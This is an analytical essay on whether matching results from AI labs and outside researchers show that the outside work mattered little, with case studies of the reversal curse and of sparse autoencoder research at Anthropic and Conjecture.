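# When AI labs and outside researchers find the same thing: independence and selection problems in judging counterfactual impact

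## What a matching result from a lab is supposed to show

Researchers both inside and outside AI labs study the safety of AI systems. Labs are the companies that train frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders are academics, nonprofit staff and independent researchers. The two groups read each other's papers and often work on the same problems. Occasionally, an outsider and a lab publish nearly the same finding within weeks or months of each other. Such an event is a convergence, and its two results are a pair.

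When a lab and an outside team reach the same result at about the same time, people tend to conclude that the lab would have reached it anyway, and so the outside team's work changed little. In October 2023, for example, a member of an outside team posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The post compared the team's paper on sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret) with *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic. One reader commented that the field was in a race "where no one team is critical".

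John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, stated the argument in general terms in 2024. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Wentworth reasoned that a discoverer probably had little of it if somebody else would have made the discovery shortly afterwards. He concluded that researchers who want a large impact should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He tentatively offered Claude Shannon's information theory as an example, since the nearest earlier work he knew of was twenty years older and had none of the core ideas.

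This conditional is hard to fault, but it gives no way of finding out whether its condition holds. Readers of a pair infer that somebody else would have made the discovery from the fact that the lab published the same thing, and that inference needs testing.

The idea behind it is centuries old. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton found some of its main ingredients in Francis Bacon, at least 350 years earlier, and noted that people had kept rediscovering it since. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. Merton credits the list with helping to establish in sociology the view that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the knowledge and the attention are in place. He called these cases multiples, and findings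 with only one known discoverer singletons. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he described singletons as "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" and supposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Because Cavendish's contribution really was missing, his case is about as close as history comes to an experiment on whether others would make the same discoveries without him.

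The modern version uses citation data. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, note that Merton had 264 cases and that Dean Simonton's list, the largest before theirs, took a decade of manual searching to reach 1,434. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an older paper in later citations, and grouped those that had displaced the same one. For instance, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937. Li and his co-authors conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But their method finds a multiple only where the papers share an ancestor, so it shows what tends to follow once that ancestor exists, not what would happen without it. They also grant that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen. That timing is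 most of what matters to anyone asking whether a lab was three months or three years behind.

### What is missing, and for how long

"The lab would have got there anyway" has no definite truth value until someone fixes two things: a deadline, and a list of what is absent. The quantity of interest is

**P(X, t) = the probability that the lab reaches the finding by time t, if the outside work X had never existed.**

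The deadline matters because nearly any finding is made eventually. Without the outside work, a lab might have had a 40% chance of reaching a result within three months of the date it actually did, and a 95% chance within three years. Two people could accept both estimates and still disagree about whether the outside work was redundant or important if they have different deadlines in mind.

Merton recognized this, though people who cite him to argue that discoveries are inevitable tend to leave it out. He accepted that when several scientists make the same discovery independently, another would have made it if one had not, but only under conditions he called "still poorly identified". Historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed, so they cannot tell how many people, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. With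 fewer people, a discovery may no longer be inevitable within that time.

The choice of X changes the answer even more. It has at least three natural settings.

If we remove only the one paper, its authors have still given their talks, shared their code and argued with people at the lab, and they may publish something similar later. P is highest in this case.

Removing *one team* means removing everything it ever did, including its earlier posts, its tools and the students it trained. A good team has more than one finding, so the lab would have more to replace than it may seem. Suppose the team has five findings, and the lab had an 80% chance of reaching each of them within a year. If those chances are independent, the lab has only about a 33% chance of reaching all five in that time. Merton made a similar point about scientific genius. He argued that others would eventually rediscover what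 a genius found, but that it would take "an aggregate of scientists" rather than a single substitute.

Removing the whole outside community also removes the other outsiders who might have filled the gap and every outside paper that the lab's own work built on.

P usually falls from one setting to the next, sometimes sharply. Suppose two outside teams are each a month away from a result that a lab needs as its starting point. If the first team didn't exist, the second would supply the result a month later, and if only the second were missing, nothing would change. Neither team has much counterfactual impact on its own, but if both were missing, the lab might wait for years. So "no one team is critical" can be true of every team in a field whose joint contribution is enormous. The 2023 commenter saw this difference and added that slowing research down would require stopping all the teams. The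 remark is about removing a single team, so it isn't evidence that outside research as a whole changes little.

The ordering has an exception when a lab leaves a problem alone because outsiders are working on it. Without the outsiders, the lab might have put its own people on the problem, and P for the whole community would be higher than the lab's actual staffing suggests.

Merton also attacked the inference directly. He wrote that some people had argued for a couple of centuries that a multiple proves all but one of its discoverers superfluous, and he called this "logically air-tight and sociologically false". His main reason was that people often overlook published results, so a second announcement makes it more likely that a discovery becomes part of science. That effect is real, but it comes after the discovery, and P(X, t) covers only what happens up to the moment when the lab reaches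 the finding. A pair of matching results can be misleading about that moment too.

### How much a match can prove

Fix X and t, and let H be the claim that the lab would have reached the finding by t without X. Let M be the observation that a matching lab result appeared soon after the outsider's. Bayes' rule then gives

**odds of H after seeing M = odds of H before × Pr(M if H is true) / Pr(M if H is false).**

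The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A match supports "the lab would have got there anyway" only to the extent that a match is more probable when that claim is true than when it is false. People who reason from a matching pair usually look at the numerator, which is high because a lab that was about to reach the result would produce a match. But the denominator can be high too, because a lab that needed the outside work can read a preprint, hear a talk or hire someone who saw the work being done, and then publish a matching result within weeks.

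In an invented example, a reader starts with even odds that H is true and thinks that, if it is, a matching lab publication has a 60% chance of appearing within six months.

| Pr(M if H is true) | Pr(M if H is false) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H after a match | Probability of H if no match appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

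The same observation makes the reader nearly certain in one row and doesn't change their view at all in another. The rows differ in how easily the lab could have produced the result with the outsider's help, which readers can seldom determine from the two papers. They also need to know when the lab started the work, what its staff had read and whom they had talked to.

A very close match may even be weaker evidence than a rough one that researchers were likely to reach the result independently, because close matches can also come from copying or from a common source that specified the details. Suppose two papers use the same method and the same odd choice of test, and are published ten days apart. The close resemblance makes it more credible both that the papers contain the same finding and that they are connected.

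The last column matters for singletons. If a match counts in favour of H, the absence of one has to count against it. How strongly it counts depends on how often labs publish what they find. If they rarely publish, the absence of a match is only weak evidence. A match may also be missing because the first result was published. Ogburn noticed that once an invention is widely known, nobody has occasion to make it again. Similarly, a lab team six months from a result may stop when it sees the result in print.

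### Errors in both directions

Two kinds of problem can arise, and one is that the results are not independent. Two results are independent when neither depended on the other and the step being credited did not come from a shared source. A collection of matching papers may include results that fail this test. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) looks for simultaneous discoveries by measuring how close papers lie in a map built from citations. Annotation of 80 papers identified 64 simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread their findings over several publications. The other 34 counted as independent because their authors mention the parallel discovery in the text. This is a fairly weak criterion, because it shows that the authors knew of the other work by the time they published but not when they learned of it.

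How much a shared source weakens the evidence from a match depends on what X is. Suppose an outsider's blog post gave both teams the key idea. If X is only the later outside paper, removing X leaves the blog post in place and the lab still has the key idea, so the match may be decent evidence for H. If X is the whole outside community, removing X also removes the blog post, and the match is almost worthless as evidence for H.

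The other kind of problem is biased selection, which misleads people most when they move from one finding to a general claim about outside research. Suppose outsiders publish 100 findings in a year and a lab publishes a match for ten. People comment on the ten pairs because coincidences are striking, but the other 90 findings don't come up in discussions of this subject. Someone who generalises from the pairs they remember will think that labs reach nearly everything on their own. The other 90 are not clean evidence for the opposite view, though, since a lab may have had some of those results without publishing them.

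This is how the main errors push the estimate of P(X, t) if nobody corrects for them:

| Family | Error | Estimate of "the lab would have got there anyway" |
|---|---|---|
| Failed independence | The lab learned of the outside work before finishing its own | Too high |
| Failed independence | Both teams drew the key step from an earlier outside source | Too high if X includes that source, otherwise little affected |
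| Failed independence | The outsider got the idea from the lab | Too low, since the lab already had it |
| Biased selection | People remember the pairs and forget the findings without a match | Too high for outside research in general |
| Biased selection | A loose standard lets different findings count as a match | Too high |
| Biased selection | The lab had the result and never published it | Too low |
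| Biased selection | The lab dropped its project once the outsider had published | Too low |

Because some errors raise an estimate and others lower it, correcting for only some of them can make the estimate worse. Suppose the true figure is 60%, contact between the teams has inflated the estimate by 20 points, and unpublished lab work has deflated it by 20. The uncorrected estimate is 60%, which is right by luck. An investigator who finds the contact and subtracts 20 points, but can't see the unpublished work, ends up at 40%. Contact often leaves public traces, such as citations, acknowledgements and lists of former employers, while abandoned and unpublished lab projects mostly leave none. Outside investigators who correct only for what they can see will therefore tend to make the lab look more dependent on outsiders than it was.

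## Deciding whether two results match and when each was reached

An investigator should decide what would make two results the same finding before looking at their dates. Any two papers in a field match under some description, and someone who already knows that both came out in the same week will be tempted to choose that description.

If the definition of a match is too loose, different results get counted as the same. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, recounts Jacob Schmookler's complaint that Ogburn and Thomas, in their list of multiples, had counted inventions as the same because they shared a generic name. Several people had invented "the electric telegraph", for example, but Morse's and Steinheil's were different machines.

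The stricter the definition of a match, the fewer pairs of results qualify. Don Patinkin found that the economists who had supposedly anticipated Keynes's *General Theory* had stated parts of it, usually in a different form and seldom as their main message. He wanted historians to define each discovery precisely and to ask whether the alleged co-discoverers "really meant it". Few of the multiple discoveries on the old lists would pass that test. None would pass if the results had to be completely identical, but then it's hard to explain why scientists so often complain of being beaten to a result. In Warren Hagstrom's survey of 1,718 American scientists, more than 60% said that another scientist had published a discovery of theirs first at least once.

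A reasonable test for judging counterfactual impact is whether someone who read only the lab's paper would still learn the finding credited to the outside researcher. If so, the two results match, even if they are worded differently. Before looking for lab papers, an investigator can write that finding down in one sentence, along with what a lab would have to show to match it.

### Question, method, result and use

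Two teams can share a question, a method, a result or a use, and having one in common doesn't guarantee the others.

If a lab was already working on the same question, it is more likely that it would have found the answer, though many teams work on a problem and fail. Researchers can also appear to share a question when they don't. According to Yehuda Elkana, the supposed co-discoverers of the conservation of energy gave different answers to different problems, and their work looks identical only in hindsight.

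A shared method is even weaker evidence that two results match. Two teams may both train sparse autoencoders but learn different things about the models they study, and they may both have taken the method from the same earlier paper.

P(X, t) is the lab's chance of reaching the finding in time without the outside work. A lab that gets the same result by a different route still counts as having reached the finding.

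Teams with the same result often put it to different uses. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Gray, an expert on the telegraph industry, then concentrated on sending several telegraph messages down one wire, which he thought had better commercial prospects. Bikard studied 39 discoveries that academic and industrial teams had made simultaneously, and found that the industrial teams produced more than three times as many inventions from them as the academic teams. So even if a lab would have reached a finding anyway, it might not have done the same thing with it.

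### Letting later citations decide

*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) avoids the old arguments about whether two results are the same by relying on how scientists in each field cite them. It builds on Susan Cozzens's study of the opiate receptor, which four teams discovered at about the same time. Cozzens found that later scientists felt obliged to share the credit, and did so by citing the teams together. Bikard automated the search for this pattern by looking for two papers that other authors often cite in the same parenthesis (Clancy, *How common is independent discovery?*). The search found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

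The 2013 thesis lays out an earlier version of the search in five steps:

1. Bikard took 42,106 articles that 15 leading journals had published between 2000 and 2010, and identified 602,134 journal articles in their reference lists.
2. He listed every two of those that at least one of the 42,106 articles had cited together. There were about 17 million such pairs.
3. He dropped pairs published more than one calendar year apart, pairs with an author in common, and pairs in which either paper had fewer than five citations from his sample. This left 449,417.
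4. For each remaining pair he divided the number of articles citing both papers by the number citing at least one. If 100 articles cite the first paper, 80 cite the second and 60 cite both, the rate is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60), or 50%. The average was 7.3%. He kept the 2,320 pairs above 50%.
5. He ran a program over the text of the citing articles to see whether their authors regularly put the two references side by side. Authors who cite two papers for different points usually put them in different places.

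The thesis ended up with 578 simultaneous discoveries by 1,246 teams.

For the larger 2020 dataset, Bikard measured how similar the papers in each pair were. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, his own account of the work, lists four measures: the rate of joint citation, the similarity of the texts, the number of months between publication, and whether a journal printed the papers back to back. Users can set their own threshold, which at least makes the definition of a match explicit. Clancy reports that the texts are quite similar, the dates are close, and many of the papers appeared back to back in the same issue.

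Text similarity is the more convincing of the two main checks because it doesn't depend on what later authors did. Back-to-back printing is less independent than it looks, because an editor who puts two papers side by side encourages readers to cite them together. The same editorial decision can therefore create both the pair and the citations that seem to confirm it.

The search misses many true pairs, which Bikard accepted in order to keep false ones out. In the opiate receptor case, 269 of the 510 articles that cited at least one of the four teams cited only one, so the joint citation rate was about 47%, below the threshold in the thesis. The search also can't find a pair until other authors have cited both papers, and it does badly when they mostly cite the more famous one. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* partly solves this last problem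 by comparing the kinds of later work that build on each paper. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists find a new way to detect scientific breakthroughs* explains that two papers can then match even if one has many more citations. Neither method can find results missing from the literature it searches.

Bikard's method also measures shared credit rather than independence, since two teams with no common author may still have talked to each other. A more basic problem for AI safety is that the method relies on PubMed, which covers biomedicine, while AI safety researchers publish many findings as blog posts or company reports. To judge a pair of results from a lab and an outsider, someone has to read both.

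### Which date to compare

Once two results match, the investigator needs to know when each team had its result. At least five dates are relevant.

| Date | What happened | Where outsiders may find a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone noticed the effect or thought of looking for it | Statements of who contributed what |
| First result | An experiment gave the answer | Code history, dates on data |
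| Internal circulation | Colleagues could read a draft | Footnotes, acknowledgements |
| Preprint | Anyone could read it | The preprint server's record |
| Publication | A journal or conference released it | The journal or proceedings |

People usually compare the last two, because those are public. What they want to know is how far apart the first results were. If every gap is the lab's date minus the outsider's, then

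**gap between publications = gap between first results + (lab's delay − outsider's delay),**

where a team's delay is the time it takes from first result to publication. The public gap is accurate only when the two delays are equal.

A shared conference deadline is one of several things that push publication dates together. Suppose an outsider gets a result in February, a lab gets the same result in August, and both post their papers in September because they are submitting to the same conference. The six-month lag would then look like a few days.

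Similarly, a team with a half-written draft hurries to finish it when it hears that someone else is about to publish. The team may have reached its result entirely independently, but the date on its paper mostly reflects when it heard about the rival.

Teams also delay papers, sometimes by agreement. The Scientist's *Simultaneous Release* describes two rival groups who learned they were close to answering similar questions. They agreed to keep their results private but update each other on publication, so that both papers could come out together. The groups may have worked independently, but they deliberately published close together. A delay by only one team, such as a lab's embargo on a finished paper, can widen the gap between publication dates. Few fields keep records that date work independently of publication, though structural biology does through its shared repository of protein structures.

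A team must have had its result by the day it published, so a lab that published before the outsider had shown their work to anyone can't have needed that work. If the outsider published first, the dates don't show whether the lab needed the outsider's work, because the lab may already have had the result for months or may have started only afterwards.

### The reversal curse

In 2023, three teams reported that language models have trouble using a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be unable to answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?"

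The first paper came from Anthropic in August 2023. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated how adding a particular passage to a model's training data would change the model's output, for models with up to 52 billion parameters. A passage had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the model's answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost to zero. This was one of six main findings in a long paper that was mostly about the technique.

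The outsiders, Berglund, Tong and colleagues, published *The Reversal Curse* in September 2023. They gave existing models further training on invented facts, each stated in one order only, and then asked about them in both orders. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it almost never did, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The team also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The team treated this second test as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

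*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), from Meta, appeared a few days later. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each beginning with the person's name. They then gave the models the other details and asked for the name. Accuracy was near zero, even when a model had all the details and only had to give the first name. It improved only when the biographies put some of the details before the name.

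Whether the outsiders' paper has a match depends on the definition:

| What has to match Berglund and colleagues | Grosse and colleagues (Anthropic) | Allen-Zhu and Li (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad question: what do models learn from their training data? | Yes | Yes |
| Method: teach facts in one order, ask in the other | No | Yes, but from scratch |
| Loose result: the order of the training text matters | Yes | Yes |
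| Strict result: a model that learned "A is B" can't answer from B to A | No direct test | Yes |
| Use | No, mainly a tool for tracing behaviour to training data | Partly, with proposed remedies |

The strict result seems the right one here, since it is what people credit to the outsiders. Influence estimates are indirect evidence for it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that such estimates performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. That is a reason not to treat the Anthropic paper as a full substitute for asking models the reversed questions.

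The teams' own descriptions fit this reading. Berglund and colleagues call the Anthropic paper "contemporary" and count it as further evidence from a completely different approach. They write that Allen-Zhu and Li "found the same phenomenon", and call that work concurrent. Allen-Zhu and Li, in turn, describe Berglund and colleagues' work in a footnote as a "concurrent study" with similar results. When authors admit that someone else has the same finding, they are probably right, because they give up some credit by saying so. Their description of the other work as "concurrent" deserves more suspicion, because it supports their claim to have reached the finding independently.

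Allen-Zhu and Li state that their paper went online on 25 September but had circulated inside Meta on 18 September. If "a few days" means less than a week, people at Meta could read the draft before the outsiders' paper was public. This doesn't show that Meta found the effect first, because it compares one team's internal date with the other's public date. Two of the outsiders, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, had noticed the effect while working on an earlier paper. The reference list in *The Reversal Curse* records that the team consulted the film database IMDb, the source of its list of celebrities, on 28 June, so the team had probably begun the GPT-4 experiment more than a month before Anthropic published. Allen-Zhu and Li don't give a date for their own first result, so the order of discovery is unknown.

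The order of discovery matters less for P(X, t) than it might seem. If X is the outsiders' paper alone and the lab is Meta, the evidence that the lab would have reached the result anyway is about as strong as public evidence can be, because the draft was already circulating. If X is everything the outside team did, including its earlier work and conversations, the dates don't establish whether the lab would have reached the result without it. Berglund and colleagues thank Roger Grosse, the first author of the Anthropic paper, for comments, so those two teams had at least some contact.

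The answer for Anthropic is different. Under the loose definition, it already had the finding in August, so it can't have needed the outsiders' September paper to reach it. Under the strict definition, Anthropic had no matching result, and the three papers don't show whether it would have gone on to run the direct test. Using Meta as evidence that "the labs" would have found the reversal curse means picking the lab after seeing which one matched, so the definition should specify the lab as well as the finding.

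Later work found that the effect depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on one test for GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversed questions by also training models on reversed text. By then Allen-Zhu was also using the outside researchers' name for the effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* and *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) credit only Berglund and colleagues when they introduce the effect. If most later authors did the same, a search for papers cited in the same parenthesis would miss this pair, although both teams acknowledged the overlap.

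## Tracing both results back to earlier papers

Publication dates can't show whether two teams drew on the same earlier work. If both read the same paper a year earlier and it supplied most of the idea, they developed only the rest separately.

Such a source is a precursor: an earlier paper, post or talk that supplied the idea to one or both teams. When it supplied both, the causes run like this:

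**lab's result ← precursor → outsider's result**

The two results are connected by earlier papers that both teams drew on, even though neither result influenced the other. The teams may never have heard of each other, and both can truthfully report that they worked alone. Two neighbours who take umbrellas to work on the same morning are connected in the same way, by the forecast they both saw.

### Conditional independence

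Statisticians call this pattern conditional independence. Two events are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know whether the third happened, learning about one of the two tells you nothing more about the other. Here that means

**P(both teams succeed, given the precursor) = P(lab succeeds, given the precursor) × P(outsider succeeds, given the precursor),**

and the same equation holds if there was no precursor.

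As an invented example, suppose a precursor has a 20% chance of appearing. Each team has a 50% chance of reaching the finding within a year if the precursor appears, and a 2% chance if it doesn't.

| What an observer knows | Chance that the lab reaches the finding |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12% |
| The outsider reached it | 43% |
| The precursor exists | 50% |
| The precursor exists and the outsider reached it | 50% |
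| There is no precursor | 2% |

An observer who sees the outsider succeed should raise their estimate of the lab's chance of success from 12% to 43%, even though neither team affected the other. The estimate rises only because the outsider's success makes it 86% likely that a precursor existed.

For P(X, t), the lab's chance is 50% if X leaves the precursor in place and 2% if X includes it. The two results can't show the 2% figure, because both teams had the precursor.

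A pair of matching results may show that the last step was easy once the precursor existed. In practice nobody knows the 50% figure in advance, and two successes are a reason to raise it, unless many other teams tried the same step and failed. But an easy last step doesn't make the precursor dispensable, and may even suggest that the precursor contained the hard part.

A common precursor also explains why results arrive close together. Suppose two teams start on the day a precursor appears, and each needs six to twelve months, with every duration in that range equally likely. The average gap between their results is two months, and the gap is under three months three times out of four.

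Any two results have common sources if traced back far enough, such as the calculus both teams learned. A shared source is a problem only if it supplied the step that people credit to the outsider. One way to judge this is to estimate how far the lab's chance of finding the result would fall without the source if everything else stayed the same. If it would fall only from 50% to 45%, the source is background.

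It also matters who wrote the precursor, because a lab would still have its own papers if the outside work had never been done. The best-known convergence in AI safety involves precursors from both a lab and outside researchers.

### Sparse autoencoders, in order of publication

A sparse autoencoder takes a language model's internal numbers at one point in its processing and rewrites them as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. Researchers train it to rebuild the original numbers accurately with as few features as possible, so that each feature tends to correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text.

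In September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which explored a possible explanation for why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Under this explanation, called superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. According to Bricken and colleagues, the paper described three strategies for finding the features: building models without superposition, applying a family of methods called dictionary learning to an ordinary model, or combining the two. Sparse autoencoders are a simple form of dictionary learning.

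Three months later Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture was a small AI safety company, and its researchers count as outsiders here. They took the idea of superposition from Anthropic's recent work and asked how to undo it. They trained a simple autoencoder on artificial data made from features they had chosen, so that they would know the right answer in advance. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely, even when they gave it up to eight times as many as it needed. They hadn't expected this, nor had "a couple of other researchers" they knew to be working on the problem. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive, but they published anyway so that others could build on the method.

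In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published the first of the two matching results, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They applied the method to public models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored each feature by having a language model describe what activates it and testing how well that description predicted its activity on other text. Their features scored higher on average than single neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers. On 4 October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the second result. They reported interpretable features in a one-layer model and studied 4,096 of them in detail.

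People credit the outsiders with finding that a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activity yields features that are easier for people to interpret than neurons. Anthropic's paper reports the same result.

### Two accounts of where the method came from

*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, written by a member of the September team, says that both teams "follow the lead" of the interim report. It adds that the writer does not know how directly the report inspired Anthropic.

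Bricken and colleagues trace the work back to Anthropic instead. They write that interim reports "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach in response to Toy Models", and that these culminated in the September paper.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The word "independently" describes the outsiders, who chose their own approach after reading Anthropic's paper. Bricken and his co-authors don't claim that Anthropic worked independently of the interim report, and other passages suggest that it didn't. They call their autoencoder similar to Sharkey's, and they credit Sharkey's team for focusing on the approach when Anthropic was exploring it as only one of several.

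Anthropic's notes from the time are better evidence than either account, because the team wrote them before there were two papers to divide the credit between. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, dated 24 May, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it was now focusing on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large study. It hadn't settled on a method. Its experiments on artificial data used an older dictionary-learning algorithm, but it had two worries about such algorithms. It wrote that these "point towards using the kind of sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al." But it had also found sparse autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to their settings.

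The same notes thank Sharkey's team for comments and use a measure from the interim report, "mean max cosine similarity". This is the average similarity between each true feature and the learned feature most similar to it. About a week later, on 2 June, members of the outside team published *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the work.

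So the interim report did influence Anthropic. At least one person who later co-wrote the October paper had repeated the report's experiment, and the team had named the report's method as one it was considering. It is unclear how much difference this made. Anthropic may have got the method from the report, or the report may only have made Anthropic more confident in something it would have tried anyway.

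The June post also weakens one piece of evidence for independence. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, the author believed both teams had been "pleasantly surprised" to find the other working on similar lines. Whenever that surprise came, some of the outside team knew by June that Bricken was using the method. Bricken and colleagues also thank four of the September paper's five authors for feedback they gave on the work before Anthropic's paper came out.

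### Still earlier work, and another route into the lab

Anthropic and Conjecture both used dictionary learning, a method that the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had developed over 25 years earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite the pair's 1997 work on sparse coding, another name for the same problem, and Conjecture cites their 1996 paper.

Researchers had already applied it to language. Bricken and colleagues list several papers that found interpretable structure in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. One of these, by Subramanian and colleagues, even used a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Both 2023 teams cite that paper. The main difference from the 2023 work is that Yun's team looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions,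 whereas the theory of superposition implies that there are more.

Bricken gave Anthropic a second route from this older literature to the method. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that he was working on sparsity in networks as a graduate student when he happened to meet Anthropic's Tristan Hume at a conference. He shared drafts with Hume, whose excitement about them led to a job. Around the same time, he became a visiting researcher at Berkeley and began working with Olshausen on sparse coding, which he described as "literally what we've been doing since". According to the contributions statement in the October paper, Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for them.

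Bricken also influenced the interim report, which thanks him for comments and, in an appendix, tests a finding from his 2022 paper about a related kind of autoencoder. He later published a paper on sparse representations with Olshausen. A diagram with one precursor and two arrows is therefore too simple. Toy Models led to the interim report, which reached both teams, but Anthropic could also draw on its own paper and Bricken's training.

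### What the technical differences show

The interim report changes how to interpret several differences between the September and October papers that might otherwise seem to show independence.

| | Conjecture, December 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | MLP layer | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
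| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate matrices | Tied | Untied |
| Autoencoder's training data | Probably too little, Sharkey later suspected | 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Features that never activate | Counted as a warning sign | Left alone | Reset during training |

The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. An MLP layer is a block of neurons inside one of those layers. The weights are tied if the autoencoder uses the same matrix to detect features and to write them back:

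**tied: x̂ = Mᵀ ReLU(Mx + b)**

**untied: x̂ = W_d ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) + b_d**

Here x is the model's original activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, the capital letters are weight matrices, and each b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

These differences, including Anthropic's use of 800 times as much data and a different part of the model, are good evidence that it didn't copy the September paper. They are poor evidence that Anthropic worked independently of the interim report, because it chose the MLP layer and separate matrices, which are closer to that report than the outside team's choices are. Two teams can start from the same source and get very different results even if one of them stays close to that source.

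The differences aren't independent of one another either. Cunningham and colleagues tied their weights partly to save memory and partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it. They found that tying the weights didn't hurt performance on the residual stream but somewhat reduced it on MLP data. A team that chose the MLP layer would therefore have had a reason to leave the weights untied, so the first two rows of the table may reflect a single decision.

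One of the differences disappeared in May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*) applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They explain that the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and that using it should help with features spread across several layers. Anthropic could have arrived at both reasons without the outsiders' work.

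Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the September paper, is eleventh of the 26 authors on that 2024 paper, which lists Anthropic as their affiliation. His move to Anthropic can't explain the October 2023 result. But an investigator who sorted papers by where their authors work now would mistake the September paper for partly the lab's work and understate the convergence between the two results. The move does matter for the 2024 result, because without his earlier outside work, Cunningham might not have become one of the lab's authors.

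### Would Anthropic have got there anyway?

Anthropic would almost certainly have reached its result without the September paper. The May notes show that it was already building infrastructure then. Its October paper has 24 authors and came out at most five weeks after the outsiders' paper, which isn't enough time to start and finish a study of that size. P(X, t) is therefore close to 1, even if the deadline is the day Anthropic actually published. The match between the two results adds little to this evidence.

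Removing all of the September team's work takes away slightly more, because its members had posted results in June and July. Bricken and colleagues discuss these posts and note that some of their own features, such as a detector for German, resemble ones that Logan Smith, of the outside team, had already found. They present the resemblance as a sign that the features are real. P stays high unless the posts also helped them choose their method.

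The interim report is a harder case. There are good reasons to think Anthropic would have managed without it. Toy Models had already proposed dictionary learning, others had used sparse autoencoders on word embeddings, and Bricken knew the field. Anthropic also had its own reasons for choosing sparse autoencoders. They could handle very large datasets, and the team worried that stronger algorithms might find features that the language model itself couldn't use. The team recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had started with tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, tried a variety of algorithms, found the problem harder than expected and then switched to language models. It didn't say when it started, so the work may have begun before or after the interim report.

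However, the team still hadn't chosen sparse autoencoders five months after the report came out, and when it leaned towards them it called them Sharkey's set-up. The report also showed, surprisingly, that such a simple method works, at least on artificial data. Knowing this makes it easier to persist with the method when the first attempts on real models go badly.

In a review later posted under Conjecture's report, Sharkey estimated that the report had probably sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He also wrote that both 2023 papers had used the report's method or a slight modification of it. He couldn't see what Anthropic was doing internally, and his estimate covers the whole line of research rather than one lab. But authors have little reason to understate their own influence, so an estimate this small deserves some weight. If it is roughly right, P is high for a deadline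 of October 2024 and much less certain for October 2023.

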